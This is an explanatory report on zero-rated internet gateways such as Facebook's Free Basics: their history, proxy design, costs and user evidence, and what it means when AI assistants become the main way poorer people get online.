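# Zero-rated internet gateways and AI assistants as the main way online

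## Who is offline, what data costs, and what zero-rating means

A zero-rated internet gateway gives people free access to a small part of the internet. A phone operator picks the services, or lets a technology company pick them, and does not charge customers for the data they use on them. Operators and technology companies have offered these gateways since 2010 to people with little money for data. The best known is Facebook's Free Basics. AI assistants, general-purpose chatbots and agents that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, now reach many of the same people through phone plans and messaging apps. The earlier gateways listed sites for users to open, while an assistant answers their questions directly.

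The people in question mostly live within reach of a mobile signal, and use the internet little or not at all.

### Coverage and use

The coverage gap consists of people who live beyond the reach of any mobile broadband network. The usage gap, now much larger, consists of people who live within reach of one but do not use the internet. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and that 2 billion do not. In the same release, ITU (2026) estimates that 97% of people are within reach of at least a 3G network, so lack of coverage can account for only about 250 million of the 2 billion people offline. The share of people online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries.

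GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, counts far more people as offline than ITU does. GSMA (2026) reports that 4.8 billion people used mobile internet on their own device at the end of 2025 and 3.4 billion did not, 3.1 billion of whom lived within coverage. The figures differ partly because GSMA counts people as online only if they go online with a phone that they own or mainly use, while ITU also counts those who borrow one. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) put the number who relied on somebody else's device in 2024 at 710 million, about half of the difference. The rest probably comes from people who go online only by computer and from different estimation methods.

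The 2025 edition has the most recent regional split on a single definition:

| Region, 2024 | Uses mobile internet on own device | Covered, does not use it | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 58% | 38% | 4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| South Asia | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 46% | 51% | 3% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 76% | 23% | 1% |

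South Asia has the largest usage gap in absolute numbers, about 990 million people, 690 million of them in India. The percentages here are shares of the whole population, including small children, which makes regions with young populations look less connected. In sub-Saharan Africa, 25% of the whole population uses mobile internet, compared with 42% of adults.

GSMA's *Africa’s Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (November 2026) reported that mobile internet networks covered 92% of Africa's population and 28% of people used them. According to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*, which reports GSMA data, the share of Africans without coverage fell from 41% in 2015 to 9% in 2024, while the usage gap grew by nearly 20 percentage points. Coverage therefore rose by 32 points over that period, but use rose by only about 12.

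Discussions of AI and connectivity often cite figures of 85% covered and 37% online for sub-Saharan Africa. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, gives both. The 85% comes from GSMA and the 37% from ITU, and the 48-point gap between them is much smaller than the 65 points GSMA reports using its own definition. Both organizations' figures are defensible, but they should not be mixed. ITU's recent figures for its Africa region, which excludes Egypt and the other North African countries that it counts among the Arab States, are close to the study's 37%. ITU estimated that 38% of the region's people were online in 2024, and The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population* reports 36% for 2025, with 55% of city dwellers and 21% of rural people online. ITU revises its past estimates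 every year, so the apparent fall from 38% to 36% is not evidence that anyone went offline.

Most people in the usage gap, who live within coverage but stay offline, own no device that can go online. In GSMA's surveys of low- and middle-income countries, the price of a handset is the biggest barrier to starting to use the internet, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, the cheapest internet-enabled phone cost the poorest fifth of people in those countries 44% of their average monthly income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. Prices have risen since then because demand from AI data centres has driven up the cost of memory chips.

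Free data is of no use to somebody without a phone, so the natural audience for zero-rating is much smaller than 3.1 billion. It consists of people who have a suitable phone, or can borrow one, and who ration their use of it. GSMA's members sell data and mostly don't make handsets, which gives the organisation a reason to emphasise handsets rather than data costs. But in its surveys, people who are already online also commonly complain about the cost of data, and independent researchers have found the same.

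### What a gigabyte costs

A customer on a monthly contract has a fixed data allowance, often large enough to forget about. Prepaid customers must buy data before using it, typically in a small bundle that expires after a day, a week or a month. Everything the phone sends or receives counts against the bundle, including the pictures and advertisements on a page that turns out to be useless. When the bundle runs out, the connection stops until the customer buys more. Björkegren and colleagues describe such pay-as-you-go purchases as typical of mobile internet in the region they study.

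They also report that a gigabyte in Sierra Leone costs about $1.01. The country's economic output per head was $509 in 2021, or roughly $42 a month, so a gigabyte costs about 2.4% of an average month's income. This is a rough calculation because the price is more recent than the income figure. The average American is 137 times richer by the same measure and would spend less than 0.02% of a month's income on a gigabyte at that price.

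For other countries, the usual measure is ITU's, which divides the price of a minimum plan by monthly gross national income per head (ITU, 2025). The minimum plan for mobile data has grown over the years, and ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2024) set it at 5 gigabytes from 2025. ITU reports that in 2026 the median price of the mobile data plan was 1.2% of monthly income per head worldwide and 6.1% in the least developed countries. Per gigabyte, that is about 0.24% worldwide and 1.2% in the least developed countries. People who buy a single gigabyte at a time probably pay more, since larger bundles tend to be cheaper per unit.

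The Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, an international body, set a target price for broadband of 2% of monthly income per head by 2025. That year, 130 of the 205 economies with data met the target for mobile broadband, according to ITU (2025). In the median least developed country, mobile broadband still costs three times the target.

All these shares use average income, so they understate how much of their income poor people would spend on data. In GSMA's 2025 figures, an entry-level phone cost 16% of average monthly income in low- and middle-income countries but 48% for the poorest fifth, three times as much. If the same ratio held for data in Sierra Leone, a gigabyte would cost the poorest fifth about 7% of their monthly income.

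ITU (2025) finds that fewer people are online, and traffic per subscription is lower, in countries where mobile data takes a large share of income. The average mobile broadband subscription carries 3.4 gigabytes a month in a low-income country and 20 in a high-income one. This is only a correlation, and poor countries also have fewer phones, less schooling and worse electricity supplies, any of which would reduce traffic. Surveys of users give better evidence on price. In 2022 Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, surveyed a representative sample of households in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. Björkegren and colleagues report that 77% of internet users in the survey said something limited their use. Of those, 66% named the cost of data, the most common answer, which is about half of all internet users surveyed. Only 11% of the limited users gave network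 quality or availability as their main problem.

This is consistent with GSMA's emphasis on handsets because the answers came from different groups. People who are not yet online need a phone first, while those who already have one worry about the cost of data.

In the same survey, 76% of people who had used the internet in the previous three months said they used social networks daily, and 29% said they used web search daily. These numbers are self-reported and cover five countries out of more than fifty, but they fit GSMA's broader observation that most mobile internet users go online every day and do only one or two things there, mainly messaging, social media and entertainment.

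Price may explain part of the difference, because in some countries operators sell social apps more cheaply than the rest of the internet. Other explanations are just as plausible. People's friends are on social networks, and a search engine is less useful to somebody in Kampala or Addis Ababa if most of the results are about other places and laid out for a large screen. A survey of habits at one moment cannot separate these causes, but it does show that for many people in these countries "the internet" already meant a few apps before AI assistants were added to those apps.

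### The basic terms

Zero-rating means not counting the traffic of certain services against a customer's data allowance, or not charging for it. For example, if an encyclopedia is the only zero-rated service, a student whose data bundle has run out can still open it, but nothing else.

Under plain zero-rating, the operator may forgo the revenue, hoping to attract customers who will later buy more. Sponsored data is zero-rating in which the content provider pays the operator for the traffic. For example, a bank pays for the data that customers use in its app, much as a company pays for calls to a freephone number. The two look identical to the customer, but they are very different for a small publisher because only publishers that can afford sponsorship can use it.

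A social bundle is a cheap or free plan that covers only specific social or messaging apps, for example a week of WhatsApp and Facebook for a small fixed sum. If a friend sends a link to a newspaper article, the plan covers the message but not the article. Björkegren and colleagues mention a related product, a basic text version of Facebook and WhatsApp that comes free with a bundle in some countries.

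All of these are forms of differential pricing, which means charging different prices for data depending on the content or service used. It includes discounted data, such as a half-price rate for one music service, as well as free data.

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, whatever its content, source or destination. A provider that follows it carries a start-up's video on the same terms as one from YouTube, so blocking or slowing the start-up's video breaks the principle. Regulators have disagreed for years about whether charging customers for data from one site but not another also breaks it, since both sites' data may travel at the same speed. Supporters of zero-rating see a discount that takes nothing away from anyone. Opponents answer that for a person with fifty megabytes left, a price difference works much like a block.

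Subscription bundles are a newer arrangement that resembles zero-rating but does not make data free. An operator gives customers a paid AI plan free with their phone contract, which saves them the subscription fee, but each question still uses data that the operator charges for as usual.

### Three kinds of control

In this report, a gateway is a service through which a person reaches most of the online information they use. This gives its owner three ways to shape what that person finds.

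The most familiar form of control is over the price of reaching a service. If one health site is free and the others cost money by the megabyte, people on small data bundles will tend to use the free one, even if another is better. They can still use the others if they pay, and they usually know that.

The owner of a gateway also decides which services to admit, and can set technical conditions, sign contracts with some publishers, or turn others away. If a clinic is not admitted, its page is still on the internet, but its patients have to buy data to see it, and those who never leave the gateway may not learn that the page exists.

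An assistant adds control over the answer itself. The company behind it influences which facts the reply includes, which sources it relies on, what it leaves out and how sure it sounds, and the user sees one finished text. A gateway that lists sites sends the user to pages written by others, and its owner has no say in their wording. Older services such as search engines and social networks also have some of this power, because they rank results and order feeds. But a person who doubts the first search result can open the second, at least where opening it costs next to nothing.

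Free Basics gave its owner control over price and admission, but publishers still wrote the pages. An assistant can give one company control over price, admission and content, for instance if the company builds it into a messaging app that operators zero-rate and keeps rival assistants out of that app. Often, though, the control is split. An operator sets the price of data, a messaging company decides which assistants may run in its app, and a third company trains the model that writes the answers. How much power each has depends on the contracts between them and on whether the user has another way to check the answers.

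Many people do not have a good alternative source of information. In survey results cited by Björkegren and colleagues, only 17% of adults across 17 countries in sub-Saharan Africa say they own a computer, so for most people a second source means using more data on the same phone. If one AI product holds all three kinds of control for people with few alternatives, its effect depends largely on what it is compared with. Compared with the open web, where data is cheap and many sources are easy to reach, relying on such an assistant looks like a serious narrowing. But many of its likely users have never had that kind of access. They have had two or three apps and a data bundle that runs out, and an assistant might answer questions they would never have paid to look up. The same shortage of data would also make it harder for them to find out when the assistant was wrong.

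## How a zero-rated gateway works: Free Basics and its forerunners

Free Basics, which took that name in 2015, let customers of certain phone operators visit a set of simplified websites without paying for data. The operators carried the traffic at their own expense, Facebook ran the servers it passed through, and outside publishers supplied most of the pages. Facebook had begun in 2010 with a free version of Facebook alone.

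### From one free site to many

In May 2010, 50 mobile operators in 45 countries launched Facebook Zero, a text-only version of Facebook's mobile site that cost nothing to use. Photographs stayed hidden until a user tapped on them, and operators charged for the data used to load them. Nothias (2020) notes in *Access granted*, a history of Free Basics in Africa, that Facebook presented Zero as a business venture. The company wanted users in places where many people had phones but few were online and data was expensive. Google followed in November 2012 with Google Free Zone, first in the Philippines with the operator Globe. Free Zone covered Google Search, Gmail and the social network Google+, and later reached Sri Lanka, India, Thailand and Nigeria. A South African operator dropped it after about six months.

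Both companies were giving away their own services. Internet.org, which Facebook founded in August 2013 with six phone, chip and software companies, also offered services run by others. Its app launched in Zambia on the Airtel network in July 2014 with 13 services, including Facebook, Google, Wikipedia, a maternal health site, a local job portal and a women's rights organisation. When the app reached India in 2015, Indian campaigners attacked it partly because Facebook selected the services.

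Facebook responded in May 2015 by publishing admission rules. *Announcing the Internet.org Platform* (2015) invited any developer to submit a site, free of charge, as long as it encouraged people to explore the wider internet, used very little data, and worked on basic phones over slow connections.

That September Facebook renamed the app Free Basics. Facebook said in *Update to Internet.org Free Basic Services* (2015) that it wanted to distinguish the app from the wider initiative. Campaigners had also complained that "Internet.org" sounded like a charity offering the whole internet. The same update added more than 60 services across 19 countries.

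Facebook now let publishers apply, but it still reviewed each application, and its developer guide, *Free Basics*, warned that a reply could take 8 to 10 weeks. Facebook did not reject sites for breaking its content standards. *On the Free Bridge Across the Digital Divide* (Sen, Pirzada and colleagues, 2016) counted 74 services in Pakistan and 101 in South Africa. Only about a fifth were popular sites such as Wikipedia or the BBC. About 5% were dubious. Some of these had dead home pages, others set off a warning about data charges, and one was a private person's Facebook page. The researchers concluded that the reviewers might not be checking much beyond the technical requirements. So the platform was fairly open to anyone who could build a page to its specifications, but many of the sites people used most had not done so.

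### Who paid, and why operators agreed

Any operator could join Free Basics on the same terms, and neither Facebook nor the operator paid the other, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016). Publishers paid nothing either. The operators therefore bore the cost of the data, as several of them confirmed to BuzzFeed News, which makes Free Basics plain zero-rating rather than sponsored data.

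Operators expected to earn the money back from new customers. At the industry's main trade fair in 2014, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that most people offline had never seen a reason to pay for the internet. He said text pages would cost an operator little to give away, and people who tried them would later buy data for the rest. His interviewer called the free service a "gateway drug". Chris Daniels, who ran Internet.org, called it "a customer-acquisition tool", in a remark quoted by the industry blog IP Carrier (2015).

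According to FierceWireless' *Facebook's Zuckerberg pushes for free tier of wireless Internet access*, Zuckerberg said in 2014 that Facebook's work with Globe had doubled the operator's number of internet users, and that the number of people using data had risen 50% at Tigo in Paraguay. In *Highlights from Mark’s Keynote at Mobile World Congress* (2015), Facebook claimed that nearly 7 million people had used mobile data for the first time because of its partnerships, and that operators were gaining new data customers at least 40% faster in countries where the app had launched.

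None of these figures compares customers who got the offer with similar customers who did not, and all come from companies that wanted the programme to grow. Smartphones were also becoming cheaper, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. The operators' own statements in Business Insider's *Zuckerberg goes on charm offensive with wireless carriers at Mobile World Congress* better explain why they stayed. A Tigo executive reported 30% more customers paying for data since its trial began. The main risk for an operator was that paying customers would switch to the free version, but Airtel's representative said that it had "not seen erosion" of this kind.

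### How the network knew what was free

An operator's equipment can exempt traffic from data charges only if it recognises the destination, usually from a range of IP addresses (the numbers that identify servers) or a list of domain names. This makes ordinary apps hard to zero-rate, because one app may use many servers and share some of them with other apps. *Zero-Rating, One Big Mess (2024)*, a study of European operators, suggests that some apps overlap so much that an operator cannot zero-rate one without also zero-rating some of another's traffic. Most of these operators exclude advertisements and outside content from their free offers, so customers can incur data charges while using an app that is supposedly free.

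Free Basics had more than 100 partner operators and a growing list of sites, and Facebook did not want every operator to reconfigure its network whenever a site joined. Its engineers put a proxy, a server that fetches pages on a user's behalf, between the phone and the websites, and asked each operator to waive data charges for a single domain. They describe the design in *Implementing a secure web-based proxy service for Discover*.

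Suppose a customer in Lahore opened the BBC's page. The phone requested an address on the Free Basics domain that contained the BBC's address, with hyphens in place of dots. The operator saw traffic going to Free Basics and did not count it toward the customer's data allowance. Facebook's proxy extracted the BBC's address and fetched the page. It then rewrote the links so that the customer's next tap would also go through the proxy, and sent the page to the phone.

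In *Inside the Walled Garden*, Sen, Ahmad and colleagues (2017) checked this from both ends by putting two services of their own on the platform, a news digest and a site with textbook pages, and opening them from phones in Pakistan and South Africa. Each request passed through at least two Facebook machines. The first was nearly always in Frankfurt for the phone in Pakistan and in London for the one in South Africa. The second was in northern Sweden or Oregon, regardless of where the website was hosted. A Pakistani user's request for a page hosted in Mumbai therefore travelled to Europe, and sometimes to America, before it reached India.

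The detours added delay, but deliberate speed limits mattered more. To separate the two effects, the researchers hosted a 3-megabyte file in Germany, close to the proxies, and fetched it 300 times over each kind of connection. Facebook's proxy downloaded data at no more than about 150 kilobits per second. The free connection then delivered a median of 120 kilobits per second to the phone on the Pakistani operator Telenor, but only 20 on its rival Zong. At Zong's free speed, a 200-kilobyte photo would take 80 seconds to load. Paid connections on the same SIM cards were 4 to 12 times faster. The operators had probably added limits of their own, since Facebook had little reason to treat Zong's customers worse than Telenor's.

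Facebook's staff were surprised to hear about the operators' limits when the researchers presented these results to them. Free sites had a price advantage over paid ones, which campaigners had worried would be unfair. But users waited longer for free sites to load, and how long they waited depended on their operator.

### What publishers had to leave out

The first rules barred internet calls, video, file transfers, high-resolution photographs and large numbers of photographs. In its *Participation Guidelines*, Facebook later replaced the vague wording on photographs with a limit of 200 kilobytes each. Sites also had to work without JavaScript, the programming language behind the interactive parts of most websites, and without frames that embed one page in another. Facebook warned in its *Technical Guidelines* that it would block any site with forbidden material until the publisher removed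 the material.

There were two reasons for banning scripts. Many people in the target countries had basic phones whose browsers could not run them. The proxy also created a security problem by putting every site under one domain, because browsers normally rely on separate domains to keep sites apart. A malicious script on one site could have interfered with another site's cookies, the small files that keep users logged in. The first reason applied to only some of the audience. Sen and colleagues' 2017 study found that about 28% of requests to their services came from very simple browsers, but roughly 40% came from modern smartphones that could have shown the full page.

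The restrictions could be expensive for publishers. In their 2016 study, Sen and colleagues found no contextual or embedded advertisements on the Free Basics home pages they examined in Pakistan, probably because advertisements usually depend on scripts. A newspaper could gain readers there without earning anything from them, and it had to maintain a second version of its site. In *The visual features of Facebook's "free" access*, Nothias (2022) recounts two researchers' interview with the manager of 7Day Daily, a news site in Myanmar, who said that Facebook had also approached other local outlets but that they lacked the technical skills to maintain a light version. Facebook did fund an incubator, run by South Africa's Praekelt Foundation, that helped 100 organisations, many of them international charities and health groups, adapt their sites.

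### What Facebook could see

At first the proxy could not handle HTTPS, the standard encryption between a browser and a website, so Facebook told publishers their sites could not require it. Within days of announcing the platform, Facebook said encrypted sites would appear only in the Android app. In September 2015 it extended support to the browser version.

The app and browser versions protected users differently. According to Facebook's guidelines, traffic in the app stayed encrypted between the phone and the website unless the publisher opted out. The proxy could then identify the site a person visited and measure how much data they used, but could not read the pages. In a browser, traffic was encrypted between the phone and the proxy, and between the proxy and the website if the website supported it, but Facebook's servers decrypted everything in between. The company said it stored only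 the site's domain name, the amount of data and the user's cookies, and that it encrypted the cookies with a key kept on the user's phone.

Users of the browser version therefore had to trust Facebook not to keep what its servers could read. Even the information it admitted to storing was valuable, because it covered visits to every service on the platform, not just Facebook. Global Voices' *Facebook’s Free Basics Doesn't Connect You to the Global Internet* (2017) also found that nearly all the policies a new user had to accept were agreements with Facebook, and only one was specific to Free Basics.

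Sen and colleagues checked some of this from outside. They confirmed that the connection from the phone to the first proxy was encrypted, but they could not see inside Facebook's servers. Facebook had told publishers that it did not cache their services, meaning that it kept no copies to reuse, but the proxy did keep copies of the researchers' images and overwrote their instruction not to. Caching hardly matters for textbook pages, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat the guidelines as a full description of what the proxy did.

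### The edge of the free zone

A user who tapped a link to a site outside Free Basics saw a warning that the page would cost money, and could then buy data or turn back. Operators hoped users would buy data at this point.

Users often met the warning. Sen and colleagues followed every link on the home pages of the Pakistani services in 2016 and found that 60% of the services had links leading outside Free Basics. On a few sites, 80% to 90% of the links did. The search engine Bing was free to use. The researchers tried five searches on it, including "Dengue prevention" and "Jobs in Pakistan", and only five of the 56 results on the first pages were free to open. Four of those were on Wikipedia. The job search returned no free results, although Free Basics in Pakistan included a job site. Bing could have listed free pages first, which the researchers thought would be easy. This would have made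 the service more useful to people with no money for data, but it would also have hidden from them how much of the web lay outside Free Basics.

The boundary between free and paid use sometimes failed. Nothias recounts that the Wall Street Journal obtained internal Facebook documents showing that technical faults had led operators to charge people for using the free version of Facebook. According to the documents, these charges totaled about $7.8 million a month over a period that began in July 2020. Such a fault could use up a prepaid customer's whole bundle without warning.

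### Discover

In 2020 Facebook began a trial of Discover, a successor to Free Basics, with four operators in Peru, and planned further trials in Thailand, the Philippines and Iraq. Discover was meant to open any website, so it dropped the list of admitted sites. It kept the proxy but showed each page inside a protective outer frame, so Facebook could allow scripts without exposing users' cookies.

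Discover still removed video and large images. Nothias describes a study of the app in the Philippines by Lucy Pei, Benedict Olgado and Roderic Crooks, who found that most sites appeared as rows of grey boxes with prompts to use data to see the photos. Users could not use Yahoo without paying, because they had to pass a test based on an image they could not see. Facebook's own site kept its features. Facebook no longer chose which sites to admit, but its format rules still favoured a site designed to work within them.

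### Where it spread, and what remains in 2026

India's regulator banned Free Basics in February 2016 along with other differential pricing, and press coverage declined. But the programme kept growing, from 30 countries at the end of 2015 to 65 listed by Facebook by July 2019, 30 of them in Africa.

Facebook had stopped updating the website that carried this list, so Nothias checked availability himself. He used a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be in another country, to visit the Free Basics address as if from nearly every country in Africa. The page showed whether the service was available there and which operators offered it. For Seychelles and South Sudan, he checked the operators' websites instead. In July 2019 he found the service live in 28 countries, including Botswana, which was missing from Facebook's list. Three listed countries, Chad, Congo and Morocco,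 no longer had it. Those 31 countries and Egypt, where the service had already closed, make up his total of 32. His method shows where Free Basics was available on a given date but not how many people used it, a figure Facebook did not publish.

In Egypt, the operator Etisalat launched Free Basics in October 2015, and the service ended on 30 December. Reuters reported that the government had blocked it because Facebook would not let the authorities monitor its users. The proxy's design makes this plausible. Facebook could see users' browsing, but an operator, or a government with access to an operator's network, would have seen only encrypted traffic going to Facebook.

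Free Basics is still in Google's app store in 2026, but new offers look more like the Facebook Zero of 2010. In December 2026, *Instagram joins SA's zero-rated revolution* (Mogotlane, 2026) reported that the South African operator Telkom had launched Instagram Basic Mode with Meta, Facebook's parent company. Eligible customers whose data has run out get 30 megabytes a day to use Instagram, or about 0.9 gigabytes a month. They can browse and exchange messages, but need paid data for sound, calls and uploads. A banner in the app offers to sell them that data. The offer includes no other publisher's pages.

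### The price of leaving

Take two services, A and B, that do the same job. A is free to use, and B uses paid data. A user will leave A for B only if B is worth more to them than A by at least the price of data times the amount of data B uses:

value of B − value of A ≥ price per gigabyte × gigabytes used by B

Björkegren and colleagues give a price of $1.01 a gigabyte for Sierra Leone. At half a gigabyte a month, the threshold is about 51 cents a month, or roughly 1.2% of average monthly income there. A user who values B at 40 cents a month more than A therefore stays with A.

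Zero-rating accounts for only part of the 51 cents. If A is a text service that uses a tenth of a gigabyte a month, it would cost 10 cents when the operator charged for both services, and B would need to be better by only about 40 cents. Zero-rating therefore adds 10 cents to the threshold, and B's higher data use accounts for the rest. If A were a video service that used as much data as B, zero-rating would account for all 51 cents, so zero-rating favors a data-heavy service much more than a text service.

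The rule assumes that people know what B is worth, but someone who has never used it has to guess, and may have to pay to find out. It also assumes that they would otherwise keep the money, but a customer whose leftover data expires at midnight can try B at no extra cost. Someone with no cash cannot buy data even if B would be worth the price.

### When consumers gain and when they lose

The same rule gives some simple models of consumer welfare, meaning what a service is worth to people minus what they pay for it. In the first, the operator makes A free and nothing else changes. People who already used A save 10 cents a month. People who would not have paid 10 cents for it now get it anyway, and gain less than 10 cents a month. Those who stay with B are no worse off, so nobody loses, which is the basic case for allowing zero-rating. But the model measures benefits by willingness to pay,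 which understates their value to the very poor.

In a second model, the operator can change the price of other data. If it raises that price to cover the cost of the free service, a customer who uses A and also buys one gigabyte a month is worse off once the increase exceeds 10 cents a gigabyte, while a customer who buys no data cannot lose. Heavier users then slightly subsidize the lightest. The price could also fall if a small operator used the free offer to win customers and a larger one cut its prices in response. Nothias reports that Research ICT Africa defended zero-rating by smaller operators partly because it could increase competition. Airtel, Facebook's main partner in Africa, was generally not the largest operator in its markets.

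In the third model, B can close. Once A is free, B loses the users who would have paid 40 cents extra for it but not 51, and it may have too few left to cover its costs. Suppose 900 people each save 10 cents a month on A, or about $90 in total, and 100 still prefer B. If B shuts down, those 100 lose the advantage B had over A for them, after subtracting what they paid for data. Consumers as a group are worse off if that loss averages more than about 90 cents each a month. The harm is therefore greatest where a minority depends on a specialised service, such as one in its own language, and smallest where B is much like A.

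Tim Wu, the law professor who coined the term net neutrality, writes in his preface to *Net Neutrality Reloaded* (2016), edited by Belli, that zero-rating can give people more access at no cost but can also favour established companies and keep new forms of expression at the margins. These models can have both effects at once. The added access is immediate and easy to count, but the harm may come later or consist of services that nobody starts.

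With sponsorship, the outcome also depends on money. *Zero-rating of Content and its Effect on the Quality of Service (2017)* models sponsored data, with free advertising as an alternative to payment. If the operator charges 10 cents a month for each user's traffic, a service that earns 15 extra cents per user from advertising can afford it, but one that earns 3 cents cannot, even if users prefer it. The paper also notes that zero-rating has no effect on users under flat-rate pricing, because extra data already costs them nothing. Free Basics charged publishers no fee, so a poor publisher could join and eliminate the 51-cent disadvantage if it could build the stripped-down site and manage without the advertising.

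## What people did with free partial access

Most of the users whom researchers surveyed or interviewed were already online and used free services to make their paid data last longer. The researchers also found some support for the claims of both Facebook and its critics. Facebook said that free sites would lead people on to the full internet, which implied that many users would be new to the internet and would later buy data for the rest of it. Critics said the sites would keep people inside Facebook, so that users would stay with the free services even when they could go elsewhere.

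### Who the users were

Unwanted Witness' *Facebook's Free Basics Is an African Dictator's Dream* reports Facebook's best-known figure, that about half of Free Basics users pay for the full internet within 30 days. According to Sayer's *Access & Excess* (2018), Facebook also said by 2018 that it had brought more than 25 million people online who would otherwise have stayed offline. The first figure is hard to interpret because some of those users may have been buying data before they ever opened Free Basics, and a single day's bundle might count as paying. The second is also hard to interpret because it depends on an estimate of how many people would have come online anyway.

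A case described on the development blog ICTworks supports the defenders better. When the Philippine operator Globe made Facebook free to use, the share of its prepaid customers who used data rose from 14% to 25%. New data users kept joining at twice the earlier rate after the promotion ended, which suggests real demand. But the evidence covers one operator with no comparison group, and Globe may also have changed its other prices.

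The largest survey of users comes from the Alliance for Affordable Internet (A4AI), a coalition whose sponsors include Google. Its paper *The Impacts of Emerging Mobile Data Services in Developing Countries* (2016) covers 1,000 mobile internet users in each of eight countries, surveyed around the start of 2016. Only 10% had ever used a zero-rated service, and 4% used one as their main way online. Of those who had used one, 88% had been online before.

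That leaves 12% of zero-rating users, or roughly 100 of the 8,000 respondents, who first came online through a zero-rated service. The share was 22% in Peru and 15% in India, but the Indian figure represents about six people, because only about 40 Indian respondents had used zero-rating.

A4AI also found that 28% of these users later dropped the free service and paid for data, 35% used both, and 37% used only the free service or public Wi-Fi. The 63% who were paying seems to support Facebook's figure of about half, but 88% of users had already been online, so many of the 63% had probably paid for data before they tried the free service. Among those who took up a paid plan after using a free one, 34% said they did so mainly to reach other sites or apps, which is how free services were meant to lead people to paid access. Almost 15% said the free plan was too difficult to use.

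A4AI recruited only people who already used mobile internet, and they answered in their phone's browser. These users are richer and better educated than the general population. A4AI acknowledges that a survey of poor or rural people might find more use of zero-rating. Someone with only a free app and no data might not have been able to open the questionnaire.

Research ICT Africa's *Internet Use Barriers and User Strategies* (2017), a study with the Mozilla Foundation, found much the same in interviews in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. According to Mozilla's policy manager, quoted in ITWeb Africa's *'Zero rating not an on-ramp to the internet'*, the interviewees had not first come online through Free Basics or any other zero-rated promotion. Mozilla describes free services as one of several ways they saved money. People also switched between SIM cards to catch promotions, and some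 Kenyans let a bus go by to wait for one with Wi-Fi.

*When The Choice Is To Delete Facebook Or Buy A Loaf* describes Romanosky and Chetty's 2018 study of 35 people in South Africa. Some were low-income users of Free Basics, and others were students who used it only occasionally. All the regular users had previously paid for internet access and had heard about Free Basics as a way to spend less. One said the savings were enough for a loaf of bread.

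### A natural experiment in Colombia

Surveys of users cannot show how many people would have come online without the offer. Sayer tried to estimate this in Colombia, where only the operator Tigo carried Free Basics when it launched in January 2015. Looking only at poorer neighbourhoods, he matched the locations of phone towers with a survey of the same households in 2010, 2013 and January 2016. If chance determined whether a household lived near a Tigo tower or another operator's, any extra growth in internet access near Tigo's towers should be due to Free Basics.

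A year after the launch, 24% of households within Tigo's range reported having internet access. Sayer estimates that Free Basics raised the probability of access by about 16 percentage points beside a Tigo tower, and that this effect shrank by about 5 points with each kilometre from the tower.

This is direct evidence that Free Basics brought people online, but the assumption behind it is shaky. Households in Tigo's range were already 5 points more likely to have internet access in 2013, and their access had been growing slightly faster. The estimated effect also turns negative about 3.4 kilometres from a tower, although Sayer counts rural households as covered up to 4.8 kilometres away. A free app is very unlikely to have pushed people offline, so the estimate may partly reflect other differences between homes near towers and homes farther away. The survey also recorded only whether a household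 had some kind of connection, so it cannot show whether anyone moved from free sites to the full internet.

### "Facebook is the internet"

The idea that free access traps people draws heavily on a survey finding that some Facebook users say they do not use the internet. Around 2012, Helani Galpaya, a researcher at the Asian think tank LIRNEasia, met Indonesians who told her they did not use the internet but then talked enthusiastically about Facebook. Christoph Stork found the same contradiction in African survey data, among about 3% to 4% of mobile phone users.

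The polling company GeoPoll surveyed 500 people by text message in each of Indonesia and Nigeria for Quartz's 2015 article *Millions of Facebook users have no idea they’re using the internet*. Among those who said they used Facebook, 11% in Indonesia and 9% in Nigeria said they had not used the internet in the past 30 days. More than half of this group said they never followed links out of Facebook, compared with a quarter or less of those who said they used both Facebook and the internet.

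Quartz also asked people whether they agreed that "Facebook is the Internet". In Nigeria 65% agreed and in Indonesia 61%, compared with 5% in the United States. The Nigerian and Indonesian figures are much higher than the 9% and 11%, but they measure something different. A person can agree with the slogan because they mostly use Facebook online, without being confused about what the internet is. Some of the gap between countries may also come from who was asked and how, because Quartz used different pollsters in different countries. One of them, Jana, reached its members through their smartphones, while the Americans answered through SurveyMonkey.

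Zero-rating also explains the pattern poorly. Nigerians agreed with the slogan most often, yet a year later A4AI found that fewer than 1% of Nigerian mobile internet users had ever used a zero-rated service. About 22% had bought a plan limited to particular services, such as a social bundle. Quartz found that a Facebook-only plan in India cost $2.50 a year, while the cheapest full data plans cost about $10. So cheap social data could have encouraged the habit even where free data was rare.

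Myanmar is the most serious example of dependence on Facebook, because people used the platform to spread hatred against the Rohingya minority, but it is weak evidence about the effects of zero-rating. The Independent reports that Galpaya's research covered Myanmar, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines, and that people in the region were more likely to say they used Facebook than the internet. The research predates the first Internet.org app by about two years, so Free Basics cannot have started this pattern, though it may have strengthened it later. Cheap data and phones sold with Facebook already installed could have had the same effect. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know which users came to Facebook through free data and what phones they had.

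### Who stayed with the free services

Research ICT Africa tested the lock-in claim in its four-country study and did not find support for it, because respondents used more than the subsidised services. But the policy manager at Mozilla, which helped fund the study, said poor respondents in Rwanda spent most of their time in free content and risked being trapped there. TechSmart, a South African magazine, reported that bundles with unlimited WhatsApp and Facebook were very popular in Rwanda, while few Nigerians knew about free offers and many distrusted them.

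These findings are compatible, since people who can afford some data move between free and paid services, while people who can afford almost none stay with the free ones. It is hard to tell whether the free service keeps the second group from moving to paid data or whether they just lack the money, because removing the free service would not make paid data affordable for them.

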